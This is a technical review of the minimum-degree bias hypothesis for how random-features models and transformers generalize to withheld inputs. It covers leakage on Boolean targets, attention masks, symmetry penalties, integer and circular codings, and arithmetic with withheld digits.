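| Network | The three 15-bit targets | Two-bit parity, from 15 to 40 bits | Majority of three in 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | Close, with small leakage | Leakage falls | Learns the minimum-degree interpolator |
| Transformer encoder | Close | No clear change | Small leakage |
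| Multilayer perceptron | Leaky | No clear change | Larger leakage |
| Mean-field network | Leaky | No clear change | Larger leakage |

The random features model behaved as the theorem predicts. Adding 25 irrelevant bits didn't change the results for the other three models. Abbe and colleagues had expected this, because networks that train all their layers can learn which few bits matter. So the transformer has the same preference as the random features model, but probably for a different reason, and the proof for random features doesn't explain it. The results change when almost no irrelevant bits are left, which is better discussed with the rival explanations.

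None of the four networks recovered the true majority function, although it is more symmetric than the fit.

### Learning rate and training time

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects leakage. Abbe and colleagues trained the perceptron on two-bit parity at a range of learning rates and found more leakage at higher ones. The network couldn't be trained at rates above 0.2. Leakage always stayed below 0.5, so by the formula from the first section, 4α − 3, raising the learning rate made the output on the withheld pattern less extreme, but it remained below −1 and so had the wrong sign.

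The proofs for linear networks assume infinitely small steps, so they don't cover this effect. The effect matters for how we read the other results, because Abbe and colleagues chose moderate learning rates that kept training stable. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, their transformer learned the minimum-degree interpolator at a learning rate of 0.00001, which is low.

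They also stopped training early. The transformers usually fitted the data within a few epochs (passes through the training set), after which some runs became unstable. Since networks tend to learn low-degree terms first, stopping early could make the bias look stronger than it would after long training, and the coefficients alone can't show whether it did.

A replication by Ma and colleagues gives some reason for caution. They trained a smaller, four-layer transformer for 90 epochs at learning rates from 0.001 down to 0.0001, or to 0.00001 for the cyclic sum. Its average errors were 1.41 on two-bit parity, 4.00 on the cyclic sum and 0.35 on majority, compared with 4, 8 and 1 for the exact minimum-degree interpolator. If the learned functions lie between the interpolator and the target, these errors correspond to leakages of roughly 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. The cyclic estimate is the least reliable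 because that network hadn't fully fitted its training data.

The leaky version of the hypothesis also accounts for the majority result, which might otherwise look like noise. Accuracy on the unseen domain should be 50% if leakage is below 1/2 and 100% if it is above. Ma and colleagues report an average of 60% over five seeds with a standard deviation of 22 points, which is what four runs at 50% and one at 100% would give. But the two transformers differ in size, learning rate and length of training, so we can't tell which of these caused the extra leakage.

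### The exception for ReLU

Random features with ReLU should have no clear preference between a product of three bits and a product of four, for the reason given in the previous section. Abbe and colleagues tested this with the target

x0x1x2 + x0x3x4x5,

keeping x0 at +1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator drops x0 from both terms, leaving x1x2 + x3x4x5.

A random features model whose units apply the polynomial (1 + z)^6 learned this function. With ReLU units, the model dropped x0 from the first term but split the second equally between x3x4x5 and x0x3x4x5. These halves cancel when x0 = −1, so the second term contributes nothing to the model's output. The model's squared error on the unseen inputs should be 5, compared with 8 for the minimum-degree interpolator.

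The three main targets avoid this problem, even though the random features model used ReLU for them, because they require a choice between degrees 2 and 1 or between degrees 3 and 2. In both cases, ReLU units express the lower degree more strongly. The close match on those targets therefore may not hold for targets with larger products.

The exception may be specific to fixed random units. The perceptron in the 2022 pointer experiment also used ReLU, yet Abbe and colleagues describe its preference for low degree as strong. The terms they plotted included x3x7x8 and x3x6x7x8, either of which the network could use because x6 was frozen.

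### Causal attention

The transformers in the main 2024 experiments had no causal mask. To test the effect of a mask, Abbe and colleagues trained two masked versions, one with learned position labels (positional embeddings) and one without.

An unmasked transformer without position labels can't tell positions apart, so it couldn't learn which two bits matter. A causal mask supplies some information about position, because each position attends to a different number of others. The experiments included masked networks without position labels because earlier work had found that they sometimes do better on longer inputs.

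The target was the product of two bits, xi and xj, in a string of 16, with xi frozen at +1. The learned function is (1 − α)xj + αxixj. On the unseen inputs it outputs (1 − 2α)xj, where the correct answer is −xj, so the squared error is 4(1 − α)². The last column of the table gives the value of this formula at the average leakage over ten seeds.

| Target | Frozen bit | Leakage with position labels | Leakage without labels | Error on unseen inputs without labels |
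|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0x1 | x0 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| x0x1 | x1 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 4.16 |
| x14x15 | x14 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 3.53 |
| x14x15 | x15 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 1.12 |
| x2x8 | x2 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.89 |
| x2x8 | x8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| x7x13 | x7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.92 |
| x7x13 | x13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.84 |

With position labels, the bias is strong in seven of the eight cases, and leakage is only 0.17 in the eighth. Without position labels, the bias disappears in two cases and weakens in a third. The two cases where it disappears have large leakage, and in both the frozen bit is at one end of the string. Freezing the adjacent bit instead, in the same target, reduces leakage to almost zero.

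At a leakage of 0.55, the network's output on the unseen inputs is only about −0.1xj, so it has learned less of the correct rule than the leakage may suggest. At a leakage of 0.47, the output is about +0.06xj, which has the wrong sign. Both outputs are close to 0, as they would be for the interpolator with the smallest total weight. These two failures of the hypothesis therefore look more like a preference for small coefficients than like successful extrapolation.

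Abbe and colleagues do not determine the cause. An unmasked encoder would have the same negligible leakage in all eight rows. With a mask, predicting the error requires knowing the positions of the relevant bits as well as the polynomial. The eight rows are a small sample of the 240 ways to choose two positions out of 16 and freeze one of them. The masked networks were still trained to output a single number, whereas a GPT model predicts the next symbol at every position, so the table is only indirect evidence about language models.

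## Changing the network to see whether the predicted error disappears

If a preference for low degree causes these errors, a network without that preference shouldn't make them. Two groups tested this on some of the same targets. Abbe and colleagues added a term to the training loss, and Ma and colleagues altered the attention layers. Both groups also trained an unmodified transformer, whose errors we can compare with the calculated ones.

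### Penalizing asymmetry

The cyclic target gives the same answer when the string is rotated. The minimum-degree interpolator doesn't, because it replaces only one of the 15 products. In their 2024 paper, Abbe and colleagues tried to exploit the difference by adding this penalty to the training loss:

E[(f(x) − f(π(x)))²].

Here f is the network's function, x is a random string, π is a random reordering of its bits, and E is the average over x and π. At each training step, they estimated the penalty from 256 random strings and one random reordering.

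The penalty reduced the transformer's error from 8.14, close to the predicted 8, to 0.95 ± 0.13 over ten seeds. The network mostly recovered the missing product x0x1x2. If all the remaining error is on the withheld eighth of the strings, the answers there are typically off by 2.8 instead of 8.

Symmetry helps so much here because it nearly determines the withheld answers. Every withheld string begins with three −1s. Unless the string is all −1s, rotating it can put a +1 in one of the first three places, which gives a training string with the same answer. A network that fitted the training data and gave all rotations of a string the same answer would therefore be right on 4,095 of the 4,096 withheld strings. The random strings in the penalty also seem to include withheld ones, although without their answers.

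The penalty doesn't quite match the target, since π can be any reordering and most reorderings change the target's value. The formula gives a penalty of about 29 for the true target and 38 for the minimum-degree interpolator. If π were limited to rotations, the penalties would be 0 and 12. So the penalty favors the target over the interpolator, but it also pushes the network toward functions that depend only on the number of −1s, which may account for some of the remaining error. Abbe and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. It has no control with an irrelevant penalty, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from symmetry in particular.

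*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) applies a similar penalty to modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number. The penalty enforces rules such as a + b = b + a. The paper compares how quickly networks reach 100% test accuracy, not what they do with a withheld pattern.

### A mask on the attention scores

In an attention layer, each position computes a score for every other position by multiplying its own "query" vector with the other's "key" vector. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Ma and colleagues add a mask M, which has one adjustable number for each pair of positions:

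softmax(QKᵀ/√d + log σ(M)).

Q and K contain the queries and keys, d is the length of these vectors (not the number of input bits), and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so adding log σ(m) multiplies a pair's weight by σ(m) before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Ma and colleagues start m at +20 for pairs of positions that should interact, so σ(m) is almost 1, and at −20 for all other pairs, so σ(m) is about two billionths. Training can then adjust the mask along with the other parameters.

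Each mask is set by hand. For two-bit parity, the mask lets only the first two bits interact. For the three weighted pairs, different attention heads (parallel attention computations within a layer) have different mask patterns.

The table gives results on withheld inputs, averaged over five seeds. The "query-key start" column shows two methods that set up the same attention pattern through the initial query and key weights instead of a mask.

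| Target | Measure | Lowest-degree prediction | Unmodified | Query-key start | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit parity | Accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0%, 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three | Accuracy | 50% | 60% ± 22 | 64%, 70% | 100% |
| Cyclic sum | Accuracy | 0% | 4% ± 5 | 59%, 0.2% | 99% |
| Three weighted pairs | Squared error | 19.25 | 14.98 ± 0.26 | 14.25, 15.11 | 5.44 ± 0.21 |

The unmodified transformers fail roughly as predicted. For the weighted pairs, an error of 14.98 implies a leakage of about 0.12 if the loss is the plain mean squared error, as the paper defines it for the other three tasks. The plain version is more likely, because if the loss were half the squared error, the exact minimum-degree interpolator would have a loss of only 9.6, well below the network's.

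With the mask, the network solves the first three tasks almost perfectly, but it fails on the weighted pairs. Its error there is 5.44, slightly worse than the 4.81 it would get by always answering 0. If its function lies between the minimum-degree interpolator and the target, the leakage is 0.47 and the outputs are close to 0. The network could also have recovered some of the three pairs and missed others, but one would have to examine the coefficients to find out. In either case, the mask greatly weakened the preference for low degree, but the network didn't learn the correct rule.

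### Why the pattern washes out of the query and key weights

When Ma and colleagues measured the initial attention, the query-key weights matched the desired pattern about as closely as the mask did on three tasks, and more closely on the cyclic sum. A worse initial pattern therefore doesn't explain why the query-key starts failed.

The difference appears during training. Ma and colleagues tracked how far attention moved from its starting pattern using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. By the end of training, the divergence was 2.2 to 2.9 for the query-key starts and 0.01 to 0.21 for the mask. On parity, most of the drift happened in the first 10 of 90 epochs.

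Query and key weights also have to process the values of the bits. As training adjusts them to fit the seen data, the attention pattern changes as a side effect. The mask stores the pattern separately, and its gradients are tiny. If p_i is the attention weight on position i, its derivative with respect to the mask entry m_j is

p_i(δ_ij − p_j)σ(−m_j),

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. For an entry at +20, the last factor is about two billionths. For an entry at −20, p_j is usually tiny.

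Small gradients don't guarantee small updates here, because Ma and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients. But Adam typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. If each epoch covers all 24,576 permitted strings, the parity runs have 8,640 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 or less, which could move an entry by up to about 9. An entry at −20 would stay strongly negative, while one at −5 could open completely. This may partly explain why the starting strength matters so much. On parity, a mask of ±5 left accuracy on withheld inputs at 0%, ±10 raised it to 59% with large differences between seeds, and it took ±20 to reach 100%.

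Persistence can't be the whole explanation. One of the query-key methods averaged 59% on the cyclic sum even though its attention pattern drifted far from where it started. The standard deviation was 41 points, so the method worked much better on some seeds than on others. Apparently, a helpful starting pattern is sometimes enough even if it doesn't last.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the extra parameters alone could explain the improvement. Masks that started at random values or at zero had the same number of parameters, but accuracy stayed at 0% on parity and below 2% on the cyclic sum. A correct mask that stayed fixed during training did almost as well as the adjustable one. It averaged 80% on parity, with a spread consistent with success in four of five runs, and matched the adjustable mask on majority and the cyclic sum.

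### How much of the answer the mask gives away

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes an "oracle assumption", since the designer of the mask has to know which bits should interact. Their results show that a transformer can represent these rules and learn them without the withheld examples. The results are weaker evidence about why the unmodified network failed, because a strong hint would be expected to help under almost any explanation.

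How much of a hint the mask gives depends on the task. For majority, Ma and colleagues designed the mask to block interactions between positions because the minimum-degree interpolator uses products of pairs. If the mask also makes the network treat the three votes alike, some of the withheld answers follow from the training data. For example, the votes (−1, −1, +1) must then give the same result as (+1, −1, −1), which is in the training data.

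Parity is more interesting because the network gave the correct answer in all five runs, even though the mask only identifies the relevant bits. The target x0x1 and the minimum-degree interpolator x0 + x1 − 1 depend on the same two bits, and swapping those bits changes neither function, so the mask doesn't determine which one the network should learn.

The gradient analysis explains why the mask survives training, but not why a network with this mask learns the higher-degree function. Blocking the other 13 bits may make the problem equivalent to one with no irrelevant bits, but that probably isn't the explanation, because Abbe and colleagues found that an unmasked transformer has a strong minimum-degree bias on two-bit parity even when the string is very short. The mask seems to change the bias itself, and the minimum-degree hypothesis doesn't explain how. Anyone using the hypothesis to predict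 a network's errors would need to know the attention pattern as well as the polynomial.

### Addition and multiplication from fewer examples

Ma and colleagues also tested masks on three-digit addition and multiplication. The addition mask links digits in the same column, and the multiplication mask links the digits that contribute to each partial product. The network trained on a random sample of the million possible pairs of three-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros.

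| Task | Training pairs | Whole answer correct, unmodified | Whole answer correct, mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4,000 (0.4%) | 1.0% | 60.4% |
| Multiplication | 30,000 (3%) | 6.5% | 77.5% |

These are large gains in sample efficiency, meaning how much a network learns from a given number of examples. They don't show better extrapolation, because the withheld pairs were selected at random, and the paper calls the setting in-distribution. In another multiplication test, Ma and colleagues trained one network on two-, three- and four-digit numbers together. The masked version got at least 93% of answers right at each length and the standard transformer at most 12%, but all three lengths were in the training data.

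*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) gets a similar attention pattern without a mask by adding a training loss that leads the model to attend to the pairs of digits needed for each digit of the answer. This also supplies knowledge about the task, but through the loss instead of the architecture.

### Changing the evidence or the idea of simplicity

A network can also recover a withheld rule because the rest of its training data rules out the wrong answer. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained a two-layer transformer on a row of cells, each 0 or 1. In the main version, each cell's next value is the parity of the cell and its two neighbors. Gray removed one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from the loss wherever it occurred, so the network never received the correct output for it.

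If the network were trained only on single steps, the minimum-degree interpolator would output −7 times the correct answer on the hidden pattern, and accuracy should be 0%. But Gray trained the network to predict four steps in a row, feeding its predicted probabilities back in as the next input. A wrong value at the first step then causes errors in neighboring cells at the second, which the loss does count. In 50 epochs, 8 of 80 runs recovered the hidden entry. When Gray trained for 220 epochs on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

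Gray presents this as proof that transformers can do more than interpolate between similar examples, but it doesn't contradict minimum-degree bias. A separate calculation in the paper shows that one step of data leaves the hidden entries undetermined, while two steps determine them. With two or more steps, the lowest-degree function for a single step no longer fits the training data, so the hypothesis doesn't predict that the network will learn it.

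Training on several tasks at once might change how a network extrapolates without changing its bias. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) analyzes an idealized learner that minimizes the total degree of all the functions it computes, including intermediate ones. For a single task, computing the answer directly never gives a higher total degree than computing some hidden variables first. With many tasks, the degree of the hidden variables is counted only once, and using them can lower the degree of each task. If there are d hidden bits and using them lowers the tasks' combined degree by more than d², the shared solution has the lower total degree. A preference for low degree could then favor a function that extrapolates correctly, although the theorem is about an idealized learner, not a transformer.

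A more direct test would change the preference for low degree without giving the network any information about the withheld inputs. The network's nonlinear function is an obvious thing to change first, since the random features theorem depends on it. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned new nonlinear functions for particular datasets and found that these functions often improved accuracy by allowing more complex solutions. On some algorithmic tasks, the new functions eliminated grokking, a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

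Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, extended the method to transformers by also replacing softmax. The modified networks learned four-digit addition two to three times faster, but many networks tuned for one algorithmic task did worse than a standard transformer on another. The addition test used a random split, so we can't tell from it whether the errors on a withheld pattern would change. To find out, one could train such a network on two-bit parity without the (−1, −1) pattern and measure its coefficient on x0x1. The nonlinear function would have to come from a different task, because tuning it on the withheld pattern would give away the answer.

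## Tests with integers in place of bits

With bits encoded as −1 or 1, the degree of a term equals the number of input positions it combines, because the square of a bit is 1. If an input can be −1, 0 or 1, its square is no longer constant, so the degree can exceed the number of positions. For example, x1² has degree 2 but involves only one position.

### Two meanings of degree

One option is to keep the ordinary degree of a polynomial, which is the largest total power in any term. Another is to count only the positions that interact. *Low coordinate degree algorithms I* (Kunisky, 2024), a paper on statistical testing, defines the coordinate degree of a function as the smallest D for which the function is a sum of pieces that each depend on at most D positions. Each piece can be any function of its positions. The two degrees are equal for bits, but for other inputs a polynomial's coordinate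 degree can be lower than its ordinary degree, though never higher.

Ordinary degree also depends on how we turn the inputs into numbers, so the claim that a network is biased toward low degree isn't definite for digits until we choose a coding. If the input is the digit's value, from 0 to 9, the function that gives +1 for an even digit and −1 for an odd one has degree 9, because the polynomial has to change sign nine times. If the ten digits are evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, the same function has degree 5, because it is the fifth power of the input. The function that returns the digit's value has degree 1 in the first coding and degree 9 on the circle. With one-hot coding, in which each digit has its own on/off input, every function of a single digit has degree 1.

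### Multiplication when one factor is always 1

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe study this problem in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*. Their main target is the product x1x2, and at least one factor is 1 in every training example, as in 1 × 7 = 7 and 4 × 1 = 4. On bits, this is the two-bit parity task from the first section. The same polynomial, x1 + x2 − 1, fits the training data here, but it would give 14 for 7 × 8.

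Pushkin and colleagues prove that as the random weights in a random features model shrink toward zero, with the number of inputs fixed, the learned function approaches a function of the lowest degree that fits the data, whatever real values the inputs take. The theorem assumes that the target is a polynomial and that the model's nonlinear function is a polynomial with no missing powers. As with bits, smaller random weights make it harder for the model to produce high-degree terms.

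The theorem determines the degree of the learned function, but not always the function itself. In one experiment, the target was x2² + x2 + 1 and x1 was always 1 in training. The target has the lowest possible degree, 2, but so does the target plus (x1 − 1) times any linear function. The model learned a function of degree 2 that depended on x1. Knowing the degree therefore isn't enough to calculate the error here. The calculation is easy with bits because the minimum-degree interpolator never depends on a frozen input.

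### A constant target that the model doesn't learn

Abbe and colleagues proved the result when the inputs are bits and the random weights have the usual variance of 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. Pushkin and colleagues show that it doesn't carry over to inputs that can take three or more values.

In their counterexample, the target is the constant 1, x1 is always 1 in training, and each unit applies (1 + z)². The minimum-degree interpolator is the constant 1, which is correct everywhere. As d grows, the model instead learns

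(2/5)x1 + 3/5.

At x1 = −1 this gives 0.2. In the earlier examples the network failed because of its bias toward low-degree functions, but here a stronger bias would have prevented the error.

The squares of the inputs cause the problem. Each unit's output contains a constant and a weighted sum of squared inputs. Those squares are also constant for bits, but they vary when inputs can take more values, so the model has to cancel them to produce a pure constant. When d is large, all units contain the constant and the squares in nearly the same proportion, so the model can cancel the squares only by using small differences between units, which requires large adjustable weights. The penalty on a constant c is then about c²d/6, compared with (1 − c)²d/4 for giving x1 the remaining coefficient, 1 − c. Their sum is smallest at c = 3/5.

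Simulations with 15 inputs and 1,024 units came close to this limit. The table gives the learned coefficients for several nonlinear functions. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, and shifted ReLU is ReLU minus 1.

| Nonlinear function | Constant, usual weights | x1, usual weights | Constant, very small weights | x1, very small weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + z)² | 0.62 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
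| ReLU | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Shifted ReLU | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Softplus | 0.79 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sigmoid | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Very small weights restore the bias for every activation function except ReLU. Pushkin and colleagues suspect that ReLU is the exception because it is zero at zero. Another reason the ReLU row doesn't change is that scaling down a ReLU unit's weights only scales down its output, without affecting which function the model prefers.

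The learned function's degree can exceed the minimum by more than one. With (1 + z)⁴ and the usual weights, the model learned a quadratic function of x1 where a constant would have fitted.

But the bias doesn't always disappear with the usual weights. When the target was the product x1x2, all four nonlinear functions that Pushkin and colleagues tried (those in the table except the square) gave something close to x1 + x2 − 1, with a coefficient of at most about 0.04 on x1x2. So for random features on real numbers, we need to know the target and the nonlinear function to judge whether the lowest-degree fit is a good prediction.

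### Numbers as points on a circle

Pushkin and colleagues also found an encoding to which the result for bits does extend. Each input is one of the nth roots of unity, which are n evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. With n = 2 the points are +1 and −1, so bits are a special case. For any n, a random features model with complex weights of the usual size approaches the lowest-degree function that fits the training data as d grows. The proof works because different products of powers are uncorrelated across the random units, so squares are no longer mixed with constants.

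Multiplying two points on the circle adds their angles, so x1x2 now represents addition modulo n. The digit 0 is the point 1. Suppose a model learns addition modulo 10 from examples in which at least one digit is 0. The lowest-degree fit is again x1 + x2 − 1. For 1 + 2, it gives a point at an angle of about 86°, which is closer to the digit 2 (72°) than to the correct digit 3 (108°). For 5 + 5, it gives −3, which has the same angle as the digit 5 (180°), while the correct digit is 0 (0°).

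The paper has no experiments with this coding, so these two answers are calculations. Transformers can use a version of the coding. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) places the inputs and outputs of modular addition on a circle, and *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) adds a second circle for a multiple of the modulus. The 2024 paper tests its models on uniformly random inputs, so its results don't show what happens on a withheld pattern.

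### What transformers learned

The transformer in Pushkin and colleagues' experiments was a 12-layer encoder with 15 input positions. It looked up a learned vector for each symbol instead of receiving the integers as numbers, so at the start of training it had no information that 0 lies between −1 and 1. All three experiments used this coding.

| Target | Input values | Always true in training | Learning rate | Lowest-degree fit | Learned function |
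|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 2 | x1 = 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | The constant 1 |
| x1x2 | −1, 0, 1 | x1 or x2 is 1 | 0.0001 | x1 + x2 − 1 | Degree 4 |
| x1x2 | −1, 0, 1 | x1 or x2 is 1 | 0.00001 | x1 + x2 − 1 | Not settled after 6 million steps; at least degree 2 |

The first result agrees with the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence, because a constant is the simplest function under almost any definition of simplicity. The second result contradicts the hypothesis. The transformer's coefficients settled close to those of

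(x1 + x2 − x1² + x1x2 − x2² + x1²x2²)/2.

When x1 and x2 are each −1, 0 or 1, this polynomial equals the smaller of the two. That rule fits the training data because 1 is the largest value, so if one factor is 1, the product equals the smaller factor. The table gives the values of the three functions on the withheld pairs.

| Withheld pair | Correct product | x1 + x2 − 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
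| −1 and −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| −1 and 0 (either order) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The lowest-degree fit should have a mean squared error of 6.25 on the withheld pairs, compared with 1.5 for the smaller-of-two rule. The transformer even answers 0 × 0 correctly, where the hypothesis predicts an error.

The prediction still fails when degree is defined as coordinate degree. The function x1 + x2 − 1 has coordinate degree 1 because it is a sum of functions of single positions, and no other function of coordinate degree 1 fits the data. The function that returns the smaller of the two numbers has coordinate degree 2 because it requires the positions to interact. The prediction also fails when the three values are coded as points on a circle, where the lowest degree that fits the data is 2 and this function has a higher degree.

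At the lower learning rate, the coefficient on x1x2 seemed likely to end up the largest. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that this run doesn't show even a leaky preference for minimum degree. With bits, a transformer trained on the same target at the same rate had learned x1 + x2 − 1.

Training time partly confounds the comparison with bits, because Abbe and colleagues stopped training early, whereas Pushkin and colleagues continued until the coefficients were stable. When Ma and colleagues trained for longer on two-bit parity, their average error implied an output of about −1.4 on the missing pattern, which is closer to −1, the smaller of the two bits, than to −3. Training on two-valued and three-valued inputs with the same schedule would separate the effect of the inputs from that of training time.

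Pushkin and colleagues leave open what drives the transformer's choice, but mention nearby training examples as a possible influence. The learned function partly fits this idea. Changing one factor of a withheld pair to 1 gives a training example whose answer is the other factor. For (−1, −1) and (0, 0), both neighboring examples have the same answer, and the transformer gives it. For −1 and 0, the two neighboring answers differ, and the transformer gives the lower one. A single target isn't enough to tell whether this is a general rule.

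### A calculation for a missing digit

The following calculation, which is not an experimental result, illustrates how much the coding matters for decimal arithmetic. Suppose a network learns a + b for single digits, and training includes every pair except those in which a is 5.

If the inputs are the digits' values, a + b is the only function of degree 1 that fits. It extends correctly to a = 5, so the hypothesis predicts no failure.

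Suppose that the digits are separate symbols and that degree means coordinate degree. The fit has the form u(a) + v(b), where u and v assign a number to each digit. We can take u(a) = a for the nine digits in training, but the training data doesn't constrain u(5). Every choice of u(5) gives the same coordinate degree, so the degree alone doesn't predict the output when a = 5.

The degree profile breaks the tie. Kunisky describes a standard way to split any function into uncorrelated parts, one for each set of positions, by averaging over the other positions. This lets us define squared weights for digits as we did for bits. The weight at degree 1 is the variance of u plus the variance of v, each taken over all ten digits. The variance of u is smallest when the missing value equals the average of the other nine, so a missing digit m acts as

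(45 − m)/9.

A missing 5 therefore acts as about 4.4, a missing 9 as 4 and a missing 0 as 5. The network should be almost right on inputs with a 5 and badly wrong on inputs with a 9 or 0. The same rule gives the earlier prediction for a frozen bit. If a bit is always +1 in training, +1 is the only value to average, so −1 acts as +1.

The form of the output matters as well. Many networks give a separate score to each possible digit instead of returning a number. Suppose a network is trained this way to give the last digit of a + b, with a target score of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. The lowest-profile fit for a missing digit is again an average over the other nine values of a. Each wrong answer is correct for exactly one of those values and so scores 1/9, while the right answer is correct for none of them and scores 0. The network should therefore never give the right last digit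 when a is the missing digit.

| Digits in the input | Form of the output | 5 + 3, with 5 missing from a | 9 + 3, with 9 missing from a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical values | A number | 8 (correct) | 12 (correct) |
| Separate symbols | A number | 7.4 | 7 |
| Separate symbols | A score for each last digit | Any last digit except 8 | Any last digit except 2 |
| Points on a circle | A point on the circle (last digit) | 8 (correct) | 2 (correct) |

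The rule in the last row multiplies the two points. It has degree 2, and no other function of degree 2 or less fits the training data.

### Which coding a network uses

Researchers can impose a number coding on a model. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes two existing methods for language models, xVal and FoNE. xVal multiplies a learned vector by the number's value, which resembles the first row of the table. FoNE represents a number by sines and cosines, which is closer to the last row.

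A standard transformer starts with unrelated vectors for the ten digits, as in the two middle rows, but training can rearrange them. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, the digit vectors of a model that had learned multiplication formed two pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd. Those of a model trained in the ordinary way had no obvious pattern. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) looked for a circle in the vectors that models use for the numbers 0 to 999. After training on 9-digit addition, a number's position on the circle predicted its last digit with 84% accuracy. After training on 3-digit addition, accuracy was 11%, about the same as guessing.

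Digit vectors are also usually shared between positions. If 5 is missing only from a, the network still learns a vector for 5 from its appearances in b, and that vector may carry information about 5's size. The calculation for separate symbols ignores this possibility. If 5 is missing from the training data altogether, its vector gets no such training, and the network can fail for a reason unrelated to polynomial degree. *To See the Unseen* (2026) finds that the vectors of symbols absent from training collapse, which prevents transformers from using those symbols correctly in logic problems.

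*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also measures degree without choosing a coding by hand. It fits a polynomial to the network's output along a straight line between two data points. The "effective degree" is the sum of the absolute values of the polynomial's coefficients, each multiplied by the degree of its term. In image classifiers, it tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than sharpness did. For symbols, the line runs through the network's internal representations, so we can measure this degree only once a network exists. We can therefore use it to describe a trained network, but not to predict in advance how that network will treat a missing digit.

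To predict errors on digits, we have to choose the input coding, the form of the output, the definition of degree and the tie-breaking rule before training. One could test the predictions by training the same network twice on a + b, leaving out every example with a = 5. The inputs would be proportional to the digits' values in the first run and fixed, unrelated vectors in the second. If the network returns a number, the hypothesis predicts 8 for 5 + 3 in the first run and 7.4 in the second. Leaving out a = 9 instead would make a better test because the predictions for 9 + 3, which are 12 and 7, are further apart.

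## Error patterns in addition and multiplication with withheld digits

Several groups have trained small transformers on decimal arithmetic with some digits withheld and examined the networks' errors. None measured degree, though this would be feasible. Two-digit addition has only 10,000 inputs, so one could run a network on all of them and calculate how much its output depends on each set of digit positions. The papers report how often an answer is correct and, in the most useful cases, how often it equals a particular wrong answer. Saying that a network learned the lowest-degree fit is therefore an interpretation of these results.

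### A digit missing from one place

In an early test of this kind, Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, 2024) trained NanoGPT, a decoder-only transformer with 10.6 million parameters, to add numbers of up to three digits. In each run they left the digit 5 out of one place (units, tens or hundreds) and then tested the network on sums with a 5 there. They wrote the answers either in the normal order or reversed, with the units digit first.

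The calculation in the previous section predicts 0% accuracy if the ten digits are unrelated symbols and the network scores each possible answer digit, but no failure if the digits act as numerical values or as points on a circle. The table shows the share of sums with a 5 in the given place for which every digit of the answer was correct.

| Place | Order of answer | Nothing withheld | 5 withheld from that place |
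|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Normal | 92.58% | 81.80% |
| Units | Reversed | 99.89% | 90.32% |
| Tens | Normal | 93.59% | 83.87% |
| Tens | Reversed | 99.95% | 91.40% |
| Hundreds | Normal | 95.16% | 85.88% |
| Hundreds | Reversed | 99.97% | 94.47% |

The prediction for unrelated symbols clearly fails. The paper doesn't specify whether 5 was withheld from one number or both, but this makes little difference because, even if it was withheld from both, the lowest-degree fit for unrelated symbols is wrong whenever exactly one number has a 5 in that place.

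These results don't establish the other prediction, because NanoGPT uses the same digit vectors in every place, so a network trained without 5 in the units still learns about it from the tens and hundreds. Lee and colleagues similarly attribute the success to the network inferring that digits behave alike in all places. The result is compatible with a low-degree rule over learned digit vectors, but also with almost any account in which the network applies what it learns about a digit in one place to the others. Giving each place its own ten symbols would remove the sharing, and the degree hypothesis would then predict an accuracy near zero.

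The network did worst when the units lacked a 5. Lee and colleagues suggest that the units column is the easiest to learn from because it has no incoming carry. But the standard deviations are as large as 7 points, so the ranking of the three places is uncertain.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues left up to 500 entire numbers out of training, about half of all numbers with three digits or fewer. Accuracy on sums containing those numbers stayed above 94% with digits in the normal order and above 99% in reverse order. The degree hypothesis gives little reason to expect failure here, because random exclusions leave every digit present in every place, and the units and tens digits of an answer never depend on all three digits of one number.

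They used both tests to argue that the network does more than matrix completion. In a table with a + b in row a and column b, each entry is the sum of a row part and a column part, and an algorithm can fill in scattered gaps by assuming this structure. It can't recover an entirely missing row, because nothing determines that row's part. The calculation for a missing 5 resolves the same ambiguity by averaging over the other digits, but NanoGPT evidently resolved it another way.

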